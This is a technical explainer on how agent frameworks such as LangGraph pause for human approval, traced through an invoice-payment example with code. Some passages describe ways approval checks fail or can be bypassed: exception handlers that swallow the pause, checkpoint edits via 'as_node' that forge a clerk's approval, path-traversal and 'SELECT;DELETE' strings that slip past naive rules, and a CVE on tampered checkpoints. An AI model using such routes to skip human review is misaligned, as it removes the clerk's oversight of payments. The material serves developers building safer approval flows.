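# How users pause, edit and resume AI agents: interrupts, shared state and resumable runs

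## What happens when an agent pauses for a person?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. Many user-facing agents can stop partway, ask the user for permission or a missing fact, and continue with the answer. Developers call the pause an interrupt when the agent's own code triggers it to get an outside answer. The general practice of involving a person in an agent's work is called "human in the loop".

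An agent works in a loop. LangChain's *LangGraph.js*, the documentation of a library for building agents, describes agent-like behaviour as calling a language model repeatedly to choose the next action. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named arguments. The function might search a mailbox or move money. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and passes the result back to the model for the next turn of the loop. Because this software is separate from the model, it can hold the request until a person has seen it. A tool call that has been proposed but not yet run is a pending action.

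### A payment of $4,200

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a clerk in the accounts department tells it to pay the latest invoice from a firm called Northfield Paper. The agent reads the invoice and proposes this tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_supplier",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Northfield Paper",
    "invoice": "INV-1182",
    "amount_usd": 4200
  }
}
```

The invoice says $2,400. The model has swapped two digits, and the clerk, who has the invoice open, can see it.

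By this point the agent also has a state, meaning the working data that it carries from one step to the next. State usually includes the conversation so far. This agent's state also includes a record of what it read from the invoice:

```json
{
  "invoice": {
    "number": "INV-1182",
    "supplier": "Northfield Paper",
    "amount_due_usd": 4200
  }
}
```

So the wrong figure is in both the state and the arguments of the pending payment, and correcting one does not correct the other.

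Three parties are involved in what happens next. The user is the clerk. The host application is the accounting product on the clerk's screen, which shows the agent's questions and sends back the answers. The agent framework is the library or runtime that executes the agent's steps. It calls the model, keeps the state and, in this example, runs the tools. The clerk never deals with the framework directly, and can catch the error only if the developers of the host application made it display the amount.

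The design determines who decides whether an agent must ask the user about a payment. A draft of the specification for AG-UI, a protocol between agents and host applications, assigns this decision to the application, which "owns the user" and determines what requires the user's consent. In LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, the agent's developer writes the pause into the code. One product can use both arrangements.

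With a pause in place, the payment goes through five steps:

1. **Propose.** The model writes the tool call for $4,200. No money has moved.
2. **Pause.** The agent's code holds back every payment for approval. The framework saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the state from which execution can restart, hands a question to the host application and stops.
3. **Show.** The host application turns the question into something the clerk can read: the supplier, the amount, some buttons, and perhaps the invoice itself alongside.
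4. **Answer.** The clerk changes the amount to $2,400 and confirms. The host application sends this back, with an identifier for the paused work.
5. **Resume.** The framework loads the checkpoint and gives the answer to the code that was waiting for it. The agent pays $2,400 and goes on to its next step.

A run is one continuous execution of an agent, from an input until the agent finishes or pauses. The clerk's instruction starts one run, which ends at step 2, and the clerk's answer starts another. Many runs contain no pause. In an example from CopilotKit's *Introducing AG-UI 1.0*, a user wants a summary of some notes, and the agent fetches the notes, updates its state, writes the summary and finishes.

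The two runs in the payment example belong to one thread, a series of runs that share one conversation and one state. In LangGraph, the host application passes a thread ID each time it calls the agent, and LangChain describes this ID as a pointer to the saved state. To resume the saved work, the application reuses the same ID. A new ID starts a thread with an empty state, so if the application sent the clerk's approval under a new ID, the agent would have no invoice and no pending payment.

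### Approving, editing, correcting and stopping

The clerk's simplest option is to approve or refuse the pending action. LangChain lists this among the most common uses of interrupts, typically before an agent changes a database or calls an outside service. The answer can be just true or false. Refusing stops the wrong payment but leaves Northfield Paper unpaid, and because the state still contains $4,200, an agent that tries again may well propose the same amount.

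The clerk can instead edit the amount in the pending tool call, as in step 4 above, and let the call run. The supplier then receives the right amount, but the invoice record in the state still has the old figure. If the agent next writes the ledger entry or emails a payment notice, it may use that old figure.

Changing the data that the agent works from would fix those later steps. To do this, the host application needs access to the agent's state. Some products provide it through shared state, which is data, such as a plan or a form, that the agent and the host application both hold and keep in sync. The clerk might see the invoice record as a form beside the chat and type 2,400 into it. But the payment call already waiting for approval has a separate copy of its arguments, which the model wrote before the correction. A clerk who fixes the form and then presses "Approve" could still send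 $4,200, unless the developers have made the correction replace the pending call too.

Sometimes a user wants to stop an agent that hasn't asked for anything. Suppose the clerk has told it to prepare all of November's payments and notices it working through last year's folder. There is no pending question to refuse, so the order to stop has to reach a program in the middle of its work, possibly with one payment already on its way to the bank. The AG-UI protocol's messages distinguish this from a pause for an answer. According to the AG-UI change list, a run can end with an "interrupt" outcome, which carries whatever the run is waiting for, or a "cancelled" outcome, which means someone deliberately stopped the run before it was complete. The AG-UI overview also has separate entries for interrupts, for shared state and for "steering", which means redirecting an agent while it works. An "Approve"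 button in a product therefore doesn't show that the user can also stop the agent while it is working.

### Why a pause is hard for software

A small program on one computer can wait for a person simply by printing a question and doing nothing until someone types. But an agent in a commercial product usually runs on a server, and the person may answer in ten seconds or after the weekend. If the agent asks at 6 p.m. on Friday and gets an answer at 9 a.m. on Monday, it has waited 63 hours.

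On the web, a client normally sends a request, the server responds, and the exchange ends. To ask a question mid-exchange and wait for the answer, a server has to keep the connection open and the half-finished work in memory. A closed laptop, a server restart, or network equipment that drops idle connections can interrupt this. If a company runs many copies of its server, the answer must also reach the copy that asked, or one that can load the same saved work.

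These failures occur well before the 63-hour mark. In A2A, a protocol for giving work to another agent, a caller's request stays open by default until the other agent finishes or needs input. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, considers this default sensible for a five-second answer but a bad choice for a twenty-minute research job, and suspects it causes many of the timeouts that developers complain about.

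The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools, had a similar weakness until the summer of 2026. A tool that needed the user's confirmation partway through its work had to ask over a stream that both sides held open (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In an endorsement published with the release, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says the company wanted its tools to confirm with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. He says this was not easy to build because Supabase's server kept no memory between requests. The endorsement is promotional, but in it he acknowledges that Supabase lacked a safety check because the old design made it awkward to add.

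The program usually avoids waiting by saving its state, ending the run and freeing the connection. When the answer arrives, perhaps days later, a copy of the program loads the state and carries on. LangChain writes that a LangGraph agent "waits indefinitely" after an interrupt, but no part of the agent has to be running in the meantime, as long as its state remains in storage. LangChain tells developers to keep checkpoints in durable storage, such as a database, once a product is in real use, because a checkpoint held only in a server's memory is lost when the server restarts. Durability was a design aim from early on, and Campos (2025) writes in *Building LangGraph* that LangChain concentrated on control and durability.

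If an agent restarts with three payments pending, each answer needs an identifier that matches it to the right payment. The data in a checkpoint can also go out of date during the pause. Over the weekend, for example, a colleague may pay INV-1182 by hand, or Northfield Paper may send a corrected invoice. LangChain advises developers to have the agent recheck outside facts such as prices and policies after a long pause, before it does anything that changes them.

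### LangGraph, AG-UI, A2A and MCP

LangGraph is an agent framework. The other three are protocols, that is, agreed message formats that let software from different makers work together.

LangGraph is a library that executes an agent's steps, and so connects the agent to whatever host application calls it. LangChain launched it in January 2024 with the post *LangGraph* (2024). The current version, 1.2.24, is dated November 20, 2026 (LangChain, *langgraph 1.2.24*, 2026), a little over a year after version 1.0.0.

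AG-UI, the Agent–User Interaction Protocol, connects an agent to the host application. It began as an internal tool at the software company CopilotKit (Tarbert, 2025, *AG-UI Is Redefining the Agent–User Interaction Layer*). CopilotKit opened it to others in 2025 and announced the current version, 1.0, on September 30, 2026.

Google published A2A (Agent2Agent) in April 2025 to let independent agents delegate tasks to one another without access to each other's tools, memory or plans. Ghumare dates version 1.0 to March 12, 2026, and MuleSoft's connector still targeted that version in November, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026).

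Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. The current version, named 2026-07-28 after its release date, is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both A2A and MCP. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

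AG-UI 1.0 matters most for pauses. It made interrupts and their answers a formal part of the protocol, and it put the rules for how software should behave on receiving messages into a written specification. Earlier versions defined what the messages looked like, but according to the AG-UI change list, the rules for handling them existed only in the code of one TypeScript client library. CopilotKit now generates the TypeScript, Python and .NET libraries from a machine-readable schema that accompanies the specification. The release also added support for subagents (helpers to which an agent delegates work), images and documents in tool results, and counts of the tokens a run uses. Older agents keep working, because a run that reports no outcome counts as a success. A draft of version 1.1 is public, but its two small additions do not concern pauses, and no library implements it yet.

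In the invoice example, LangGraph could run the accounts agent and AG-UI could carry its question to the clerk's screen. The agent might reach the payment service through MCP and, if the company's bank had its own agent, connect to it through A2A. A product can use any of these without the rest. If it uses several, questions may also come from the payment service, which may require a confirmation, or from the bank's agent, which may lack an account number. Unless the accounts agent can answer these questions, the host application has to show them to the clerk too.

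## How does LangGraph stop a run and start it again?

In LangGraph, a developer writes the agent as a graph. Each node is an ordinary function that reads the state, does some work and returns changes to the state. The edges determine which node runs next. In the accounts agent, one node might call the model, another ask the clerk and a third send the money. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every step, where a step is one node or several nodes running in parallel. Each checkpoint holds the state and the names of the nodes due to run next.

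A node pauses a run by calling `interrupt()`. The launch note, LangChain's *interrupt*, cites Python's `input()` as the inspiration. That function prints a question and waits for someone to type. The two look alike in code, but once the answer arrives, a program using `input()` continues from the line where it stopped, while LangGraph reruns the whole node from its first line. Most of the rules for using interrupts safely follow from this rerun.

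### From question to answer

A pause and its answer take six steps:

1. The node calls `interrupt()` with a payload, which is the question plus whatever data the host application needs to show. The payload has to be plain data that fits in JSON, such as text, numbers and lists.
2. The function raises a special exception. An exception abandons the running function and passes up through the code that called it until something catches it. Here LangGraph's runtime catches it.
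3. The runtime saves a checkpoint under the thread ID.
4. The run ends and the caller receives the payload, under the key `__interrupt__` in the result.
5. When the answer is ready, the caller invokes the graph again with the same thread ID and a `Command(resume=...)` containing the answer.
6. The runtime loads the checkpoint and starts the node again. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of raising the exception, and the node continues.

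For the Northfield Paper invoice, the calling side looks like this:

```python
config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "northfield-1182"}}

# Friday, 6 p.m.
result = graph.invoke({"task": "Pay the latest Northfield Paper invoice"}, config)
question = result["__interrupt__"][0].value     # what the clerk should see

# Monday, 9 a.m.
graph.invoke(Command(resume={"approved": True, "amount_usd": 2400}), config)
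```

Resuming a run requires both the thread ID, which selects the saved state, and the `Command`, which marks the call as an answer. LangChain warns that reusing a thread ID alone does not resume a run, because ordinary input on an existing thread starts new work on top of the saved state. If a host application sends the clerk's "yes, but make it $2,400" as a normal chat message, that message does not answer the waiting `interrupt()` call.

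Because `interrupt()` pauses a run by raising an exception, a program's own error handling can accidentally prevent the pause. Programmers often wrap risky code in a `try` block followed by a catch-all `except`, so that a network error doesn't crash the program. If the `interrupt()` call is inside such a block, the `except` catches its exception, which never reaches the runtime. The program then carries on after the block, and if the next line pays the supplier, the payment goes out without anyone seeing the question. LangChain tells developers to keep `interrupt()` out of catch-all blocks or to catch only specific errors.

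### One approval, two records

Suppose the company wants its ledger to show payments that are waiting for approval. A developer might write this node:

```python
def review_payment(state):
    call = state["pending_call"]                # Northfield Paper, $4,200
    record_id = ledger.create_record(call, status="awaiting approval")

    answer = interrupt({"question": "Pay this invoice?", "payment": call})

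    if answer["approved"]:
        ledger.approve(record_id, answer["amount_usd"])
    return {"answer": answer}
```

On Friday the node creates record 501 and pauses. On Monday the clerk corrects the amount and approves. LangGraph starts the node from the top, so it creates record 502, reaches `interrupt()`, gets the answer and approves the record it has just made. The ledger now contains:

| Record | Created | Amount | Status |
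|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Friday, 6 p.m. | $4,200 | awaiting approval |
| 502 | Monday, 9 a.m. | $2,400 | approved |

The node no longer has record 501's number, which was in a local variable and was lost when the exception was raised. The exception came before the `return` line that could have saved the number to the state. Record 501 will remain unapproved until someone notices it, and a colleague who finds it may pay Northfield Paper another $4,200.

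LangChain's *Interrupts* has a similar example, in which a node writes an audit record before asking for approval and leaves an extra one with every resume. One repair is to move the write below the `interrupt()` call. For the accounts department that would defeat the purpose, since the ledger would show nothing over the weekend. Splitting the work into separate nodes keeps the record and removes the duplicate:

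```python
def record_request(state):
    record_id = ledger.create_record(state["pending_call"], status="awaiting approval")
    return {"record_id": record_id}

def ask_clerk(state):
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Pay this invoice?", "payment": state["pending_call"]})
    return {"answer": answer}

def pay(state):
    answer = state["answer"]
    if answer["approved"]:
        ledger.approve(state["record_id"], answer["amount_usd"])
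        bank.pay(state["pending_call"], answer["amount_usd"])

# order: record_request -> ask_clerk -> pay
```

On Friday, `record_request` finishes and LangGraph saves its record number in a checkpoint. On Monday, LangGraph restarts only `ask_clerk`, which has the question on its first line.

The payment can still be sent twice if the server crashes after the bank has accepted it but before `pay` has finished, because a retry runs `pay` again. Making the operation idempotent prevents this, since repeating an idempotent operation has the same effect as doing it once. For the ledger, the agent could create or update a single record under the invoice number INV-1182 instead of adding a new one each time. For the payment, it could send an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

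LangChain's *Durable execution* offers another fix for nodes that are awkward to split. The developer wraps each operation in a "task", and LangGraph saves the task's result and reuses it on resume instead of running the operation again. In December 2025, sambhavk, in *[langgraph]: Document @task checkpointing limitation when using LangGraph API server* reported that tasks inside graph nodes still ran again on LangGraph's API server, with no error message. The server supplied the checkpoint storage only when a run started, but the code that looks up saved task results needed it earlier. Saved node results were unaffected, so separate nodes are the safer choice.

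The same bug report contains an example that worries me less for its duplicates than for its answers.

 

In it, a node picks a sports player at random, asks the user to confirm the choice and pauses. After the resume, the node picks again and may record the user's "yes" against a different player. A language model's output can vary too. If one node has the model write the payment and then asks the clerk to approve it, the model writes the payment again on Monday, perhaps with another amount, and the clerk's approval applies to a call that the clerk never saw. A post on LangChain's forum, *Twice execution of agent when using the interrupt*, describes a milder form of this problem, in which an agent produced a second message because its node had run twice. Putting the model call in an earlier node avoids the problem, because LangGraph has already saved that node's output.

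A node also restarts if the question is in a nested graph that it calls, such as a helper agent that checks suppliers. According to LangChain's *Add human-in-the-loop*, an older guide, the parent node and the node with the question each run twice, while a node that had already finished inside the nested graph runs once. Code in the parent node therefore needs the same precautions, even though it contains no `interrupt()`.

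### Several questions in one node

A node can call `interrupt()` more than once. Each answer restarts the node, so LangGraph has to return earlier answers to the calls that already received them. According to LangChain's reference page *interrupt*, each execution of a node has its own list of answers, which LangGraph matches to the calls in the order the node reaches them.

LangGraph's published JavaScript code matches answers to `interrupt()` calls by position, using a counter that goes up by one with each call. If the list of answers has one at that position, the function returns it. If not, and the caller has just supplied a new answer, the function adds that answer to the list and returns it. Otherwise it raises the exception. The code never compares the current question with the one that the person answered.

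This works as long as the node reaches the same questions in the same order every time. In a failing example from the older guide, a node asks for a name if the state has none, then for an age if the state has none. The caller answers "John" to the first question, but the same command also writes a name into the state. When the node restarts, it finds the name and skips that question. The age question is now the first one it reaches, so it receives the first answer and the program prints "Age: John".

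The mistake is harder to spot when the answers are numbers. Suppose a node asks for an invoice's cost centre only if the ledger doesn't list one, and then asks for the amount. On Friday the cost centre is missing, so the node asks for it and the run pauses. Over the weekend a colleague adds it to the ledger. On Monday the clerk answers the original question with the cost centre, 7100. The restarted node skips that question and uses 7100 as the amount. The JavaScript code checks that the number of saved answers fits the counter, but here both are zero, so it reports no error. The agent then prepares a payment of $7,100. Putting each question in its own node avoids this, because each node then has only one answer to match.

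Putting `interrupt()` in a loop that repeats until the answer is valid causes a different problem, because every resume restarts the node and replays all the earlier rounds. If the loop writes a log entry before each question and the clerk types three unusable amounts followed by a good one, the log will contain 14 entries for four questions. LangChain taught this pattern for a long time, and the JavaScript edition of its *Interrupts* still did in May 2026.

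LangChain now recommends asking once per execution of the node. If the answer is invalid, the node saves an error message in the state and returns, and an edge leads back to the same node, which asks again with the new message. In the example, the log would then contain eight entries, two per question, because each resume still restarts the node once. The log line would still need to be idempotent or move elsewhere, but the number of repeats per question would no longer grow with each mistake.

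### Parallel questions and typed answers

Position is no help when questions come from nodes running side by side. If the agent prepares payments to three suppliers in parallel, three nodes may pause in the same step, and the clerk may answer them in any order. Each interrupt therefore comes with an ID, and the caller can send back a map from IDs to answers:

```python
graph.invoke(Command(resume={
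    "a41f": {"approved": True, "amount_usd": 2400},    # Northfield Paper
    "c07b": {"approved": False},                       # a duplicate invoice
    "e932": {"approved": True, "amount_usd": 310},     # courier
}), config)
```

LangChain introduced this in version 0.4, and its release note, *LangGraph v0.4*, recommends it for parallel tool calls whose interrupts arrive out of order. The JavaScript code computes the ID from the place in the graph where the pause occurred, not from the question. Two questions raised at once from the same place would therefore get the same ID, and the map could hold only one answer for both. Giving each payment its own parallel node keeps the IDs distinct.

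Since version 1.2.12 of the Python library, the developer can also give `interrupt()` a response schema, which describes the answer's expected fields and their types. For a payment, the schema might require `approved` to be true or false and `amount_usd` to be a number. LangGraph sends the schema to the host application with the question, so the application can build a form with a checkbox and a number field. On resume, LangGraph checks the answer against the schema. If the answer doesn't fit, the caller gets an error and can send a corrected answer on the same thread.

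Whether LangGraph checks an answer depends on how the developer writes the schema. It validates answers against Python types such as a Pydantic model, a class that defines fields and their types. If the developer supplies a raw JSON Schema, LangGraph passes it to the host application but does not enforce it. From version 1.4.16, the JavaScript library likewise validates answers only against schemas written with the Zod library. In either language, a type check would accept $4,200 in place of $2,400, and it would not have caught the cost centre that became an amount.

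### Breakpoints for debugging

LangGraph can also pause at static breakpoints, which need no code inside the node. The graph stops every time it is about to run a node listed in `interrupt_before` or has just run one listed in `interrupt_after`. A developer can set these breakpoints when building the graph or for a single run. To resume, the developer invokes the graph with `None` as the input.

A static breakpoint before `pay` would stop the Northfield Paper payment, but it would also stop every other payment, whether for $4 or $40,000. An `interrupt()` call can instead depend on a condition such as the amount. The breakpoint also has no payload to show the clerk and no place for an answer, because `None` only means "go on". LangChain advises against static breakpoints for human approval and reserves them for debugging, when a developer wants to step through the graph and look at the state.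 LangChain also offers ready-made approval middleware, which pauses before chosen tools without a hand-written `interrupt()` call.

### Reading, editing and forking a checkpoint

Because a paused run exists as saved data, other code can look at it and change it. `get_state` returns the latest checkpoint of a thread, including the state, the nodes due next and any waiting interrupts. `get_state_history` returns the whole series, newest first. From there a caller can continue in several ways:

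| Call | What happens |
|---|---|
| `invoke(new_input, config)` | New work starts on top of the saved state |
| `invoke(Command(resume=answer), config)` | The waiting `interrupt()` receives the answer |
| `invoke(None, config)` | The run continues after a breakpoint or a failure |
| `invoke(None, old_checkpoint)` | The run replays from an earlier point |
| `update_state(old_checkpoint, changes)`, then `invoke(None, new_checkpoint)` | The run forks from an earlier point with changed data |

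LangChain calls the last two "time travel". LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains that nodes before the chosen checkpoint keep their saved results, while nodes after it run again, including their model calls and requests to outside services. Interrupts in those nodes also pause the run again and wait for new answers.

A fork can correct both copies of the wrong figure in the invoice example. The developer's code finds the checkpoint from just before the model wrote the payment, changes the amount in the invoice record to $2,400 and continues from there. The model writes a new payment from the corrected record, and the clerk gets a new question about it.

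`update_state` adds a new checkpoint and leaves the old ones in place. It combines new values with existing ones using the state's rules, which LangGraph calls reducers. If the reducer for the invoice list appends new entries, trying to change a $4,200 invoice to $2,400 adds a second invoice and leaves the first in place. A fork changes nothing outside LangGraph. If the agent has already paid, going back to an earlier checkpoint does not return the money, and running forward again can send it a second time unless the bank recognises the duplicate.

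A caller of `update_state` can name a node with `as_node`. LangGraph then records the change as if that node had made it and continues with the node after it. LangChain lists skipping a node as one use of this option. In the payment graph, anyone with permission to edit checkpoints could therefore approve a payment in the clerk's place by writing `{"approved": True, "amount_usd": 4200}` into the state as the output of `ask_clerk`, and LangGraph would run `pay` next.

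Code that runs alongside the graph needs only the graph, its checkpoint storage and a thread ID to do any of this. Code running elsewhere can do the same through LangChain's Agent Server, using `threads.get_history` and `threads.update_state`. An administrator's tool with direct access to the storage can leave out the thread ID and list every thread's checkpoints, which in a shared product could include every customer's conversations.

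Writing directly to the storage was once even more dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775*, an entry in a database of software flaws, describes how anyone who could alter stored checkpoints could make the application run code of their choosing. The entry lists a fix, which it describes as a second line of defence because an intruder with that access has usually done serious harm already.

The clerk has this access only if the host application provides it. Some interface libraries make it easier to provide. For example, assistant-ui's *Interrupts and message editing* describes how a chat interface can use LangGraph's checkpoints to let people edit earlier messages in the chat.

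### When the answer comes late

LangGraph restores the state exactly as it was on Friday, which is a problem if the invoice has changed by Monday. LangChain advises re-reading prices, stock levels or policies after a long pause, so the code for this belongs after the answer and before the action, which in the repaired graph is the start of `pay`. The node would fetch INV-1182 again, stop if a colleague had already paid it, and send the clerk a new question if the amount due was no longer the $2,400 that the clerk approved. A check before the `interrupt()` call would not be enough. It would run again on resume and might fetch the new invoice, but the clerk would have answered based on the old one.

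Sometimes people make the decision in another system. For example, the company's bank may require a second manager to release large payments in the bank's own portal. The agent can still pause while this happens, but a resume then shows only that somebody told the agent to continue. LangChain recommends treating the resume as an acknowledgement and looking up the decision in the system where it was made.

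For the bank payment, one node submits the request and saves the bank's reference number in a checkpoint, and a separate node pauses. On resume, the agent uses the reference number to check the payment's status. If the manager hasn't decided yet, the agent pauses again without submitting a second request. If the clerk wants a different amount, the agent has to submit a new request for approval. Otherwise, an answer to `interrupt()` could change the amount from $2,400 to $4,200, and the agent would use the manager's approval of $2,400 for the larger payment.

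## Which actions wait for a person, and what answers may the person give?

Writing an `interrupt()` call by hand for every risky action soon becomes repetitive, because the code that holds a payment for approval looks much like the code that holds an email. LangChain's approval middleware, which sits between the model and the tools, avoids this repetition. It compares each tool call the model proposes with a policy and raises an interrupt if the policy requires one (LangChain, *Human-in-the-loop*). The policy also limits which answers the person may give.

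### Choosing the calls that wait

The policy is a map called `interrupt_on`, from tool names to settings. `True` pauses every call to the tool and permits any kind of answer. `False` lets every call run. A longer entry lists the permitted answers and can add a condition. For the accounts agent, the developer might write:

```python
def over_1000(request):
    return request.tool_call["args"]["amount_usd"] > 1000

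HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_on={
        "pay_supplier": {
            "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"],
            "when": over_1000,
        },
        "ask_user": {"allowed_decisions": ["respond"]},
        "read_invoice": False,
    },
    interrupt_mode="per_call",
)
```

The agent can now read invoices and make payments of up to $1,000 without asking a person. The $4,200 payment to Northfield Paper waits for a person because the function under `when` receives the proposed call and returns `True`.

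That function reads the amount the model wrote, though, which may be wrong. If the model had misread a $42,000 invoice as $420, the same rule would have let the payment through without anyone seeing it.

Rules that check text are easy to get wrong too. One of LangChain's examples pauses any attempt to write a file whose path doesn't start with `/workspace/`. The path `/workspace/../payroll.csv` would pass this check, even though the two dots lead back out of the folder. Another example pauses database queries unless they begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading data. A query that begins with `SELECT` and has a `DELETE` after a semicolon would pass, and some database connections would run both. These are short teaching examples, but developers copy such examples into their own code.

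In LangChain, a tool that is missing from the map runs without review, according to the *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware* class reference. So if a developer gives the agent a `refund_customer` tool but forgets to add it to the map, the agent can issue refunds without anyone reviewing them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the opposite default in its Manual mode, where it asks before every action except reading, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user or the organisation can add exceptions, and if they forget one, the user gets an extra prompt.

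### Approve, edit, reject and respond

The middleware recognises four answers, which it calls decisions. If the $4,200 payment is waiting, they have these effects:

| Decision | What runs | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `approve` | The payment of $4,200 | The tool's ordinary result |
| `edit` | The payment with the clerk's arguments | A note about the change, then the tool's result |
| `reject` | Nothing | An error, with the clerk's reason if there is one |
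| `respond` | Nothing | The clerk's text, as a successful tool result |

After a person approves a call, the model receives exactly what it would have received without a pause, and the result contains no record of the review.

To edit the payment, the host application sends a complete replacement for the arguments:

```json
{
  "type": "edit",
  "edited_action": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "args": {
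      "supplier": "Northfield Paper",
      "invoice": "INV-1182",
      "amount_usd": 2400
    }
  }
}
```

Sending only the new amount would fail, because the tool requires the other two fields. Omitting an optional field is riskier. If `pay_supplier` accepted an optional payment date and the host application left it out of the edit, the payment would go out without the date the model had set.

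Edits can also confuse the model. Its earlier message still contains the proposed $4,200, but the next message is a confirmation for $2,400. The model might treat this as a tool failure and try again, or act as if Northfield is still owed $1,800. LangChain warns that large edits can make the model reconsider its approach, run a tool several times or do something unexpected, and advises reviewers to change as little as possible.

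The middleware now inserts a note for the model before the tool's result, stating that a human reviewer replaced the call on purpose. The note includes the arguments that ran and the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." Developers can reword or remove the note. In JavaScript, it appears only when the middleware requests a decision on each call separately, according to the JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*.

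The note is still only text that the model reads, and LangChain has kept its warning about large edits. Correcting two digits doesn't disrupt the agent's plan, but replacing Northfield Paper with a different supplier does, since the model may already have drafted an email to Northfield or planned a ledger entry around it. In that case, refusing the call and giving a reason is probably better, because the model then writes a new call itself. This takes another model turn and usually means another question for the clerk.

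If the clerk refuses the payment without giving a reason, the default message tells the model that the tool did not run and that it should not retry the same call unless the user asks, but it doesn't include the right amount. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* for Deep Agents, its package for longer tasks, recommends that a refusal state whether the agent should give up, ask a question or try something safer. The clerk's host application could send "The user refused this payment. The invoice total is $2,400. Prepare a new payment for that amount."

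The Python middleware puts the reason after a sentence stating that the user rejected the call. The JavaScript version passes on only the reason, marked as an error. If a clerk using the JavaScript version types "wrong amount", the model receives an error that could equally have come from the bank's software. JavaScript developers therefore have more reason to write out a full sentence stating that the user rejected the call.

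`respond` is for tools that only collect a person's answer. An `ask_user` tool might show the clerk the question "Which cost centre?", and the clerk's reply, "7100", becomes the tool's result. If the clerk instead uses `respond` to answer the $4,200 payment call with "No, that's too much", the bank receives nothing, but the model receives a successful result from `pay_supplier`. The text may confuse the model, or the model may mark INV-1182 as paid. LangChain tells developers never to use `respond` to refuse a tool that changes something.

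The setting `True` makes this mistake easier because it permits all four decisions. A host application that builds its buttons from that list would let the clerk answer a proposed payment with free text. Listing the permitted decisions for each tool, as in the policy above, prevents the mistake. The names also have a confusing history. A note on an early version of the middleware shows that LangChain once planned to rename `respond` to `reject`. They are now separate decisions with opposite meanings for the model.

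The host application, like the model, can treat a person's answer as a tool result. If it displays tool results in the chat, the clerk's sentence may look like output from the payment service. According to LangChain's *human in the loop*, the middleware has marked the messages it creates for `reject` and `respond` since version 1.6.7 of the JavaScript library, so the host application can label them as a person's decision.

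### One question per turn or one per call

A model can propose several tool calls in one turn. By default, the middleware raises one interrupt that lists all the calls needing review, and the host application returns a list of decisions in the same order. LangChain calls this batched mode. In per-call mode, which the accounts policy uses, each call raises its own interrupt, and the host application answers each interrupt by its ID.

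Batched mode matches decisions to actions by their order. If a screen sorts three payments by amount and returns the decisions in that order, batched mode may apply the clerk's approval of the courier's $310 payment to Northfield's $4,200 payment. Per-call mode avoids this.

Batched mode pauses after the model's turn, before any tool runs, so a harmless file search waits for the clerk's decision along with the payments. In per-call mode, the search runs immediately, and each payment runs as soon as the clerk has answered for it. LangChain accepted the delay when it introduced batching, reasoning that the model can't take another turn until every tool has finished anyway, but noted that a slow tool that needs no approval would delay the run.

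In per-call mode, each interrupt gives the host application a response schema that lists the decisions the tool permits and the arguments an edit must contain. Unlike in batched mode, an edit can't switch to another tool. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release.

A host application can gather separate questions on one screen, so the clerk need not notice the difference. TanStack, which makes libraries for web interfaces, offers a single command that approves or refuses a whole queue. The command works only if every item is a tool approval that needs no edits or extra information, so the clerk can't use it if the queue includes a question about a missing cost centre.

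### A refusal that fails and a payment that runs twice

LangChain documents two ways the middleware can act against the clerk's answer or repeat an action, both caused by how a run resumes.

In the first, the `when` function runs again on resume and may return a different result. Suppose the company pauses payments to any supplier that isn't on its approved list. On Friday, Northfield isn't on the list, so its payment waits. Over the weekend, a colleague adds it. On Monday, the clerk sees that the amount is wrong and rejects the payment. The middleware runs the rule again, and because Northfield is now on the list, the $4,200 payment goes through. LangChain states that the middleware ignores the answer in this case, even a `reject`. In batched mode, it raises an error if the result has changed for only some of the calls, but here there is only one call.

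The rule therefore has to give the same result for the same call every time. A rule that looks only at the call's arguments will do this unless someone changes its code during the pause. Raising the limit from $1,000 to $5,000 over the weekend, for example, would have the same effect as adding Northfield to the list. If a decision depends on outside facts, it is safer to pause every payment and show those facts to the clerk. The middleware lets the developer generate a call's description from the agent's state, so the description could mention that Northfield is a new supplier.

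The second failure occurs in per-call mode when the host application sends several answers together and one of them is invalid. Suppose the clerk corrects Northfield's payment to $2,400, refuses a duplicate invoice and changes the courier's amount to "310 dollars", where the tool expects a number. LangGraph reports an error, but the agent may already have paid Northfield, even though the question about that payment still appears as pending. If it has, the agent pays Northfield another $2,400 when the clerk fixes the courier's amount and presses "Confirm all" again.

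To prevent this, LangChain advises checking every answer against its schema before sending the group, or sending the answers one at a time. An idempotency key on the payment would also help.

The order of the middleware list matters too. Many agents have retry middleware, which repeats a tool call after an error. If the retry middleware wraps the approval middleware, the clerk may have to answer the same question again after a payment fails, and an invalid answer can trigger a retry or go back to the model as a tool error. Listing the approval middleware first prevents this.

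### Genkit and the OpenAI Agents SDK

LangChain keeps the approval policy outside the tools, while Genkit, Google's framework for AI applications, lets developers put it in a tool's own code. In an example from Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, a tool that runs shell commands first checks whether the command is risky and whether someone has already approved it. If the command is risky and unapproved, the tool pauses. Every agent that uses the tool gets the same check, and developers don't have to remember to list the tool in a separate map. But a security team that wants to know which actions need approval has to read the code of every tool.

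Genkit offers two ways to continue. With `restart`, the tool runs again, for instance after an approval or a fresh login. With `respond`, the host application supplies the tool's result. Genkit has no counterpart to LangChain's `edit`. To protect the server from forged answers, it compares a restart with the session's history and requires the original input to be unchanged. The clerk could therefore approve or decline the $4,200, but the model would have to propose $2,400 as a new call. LangChain's `edit` is quicker for the clerk, but it lets anyone who can answer the agent choose the amount and the recipient, so the host application has to make sure that only the right people can answer.

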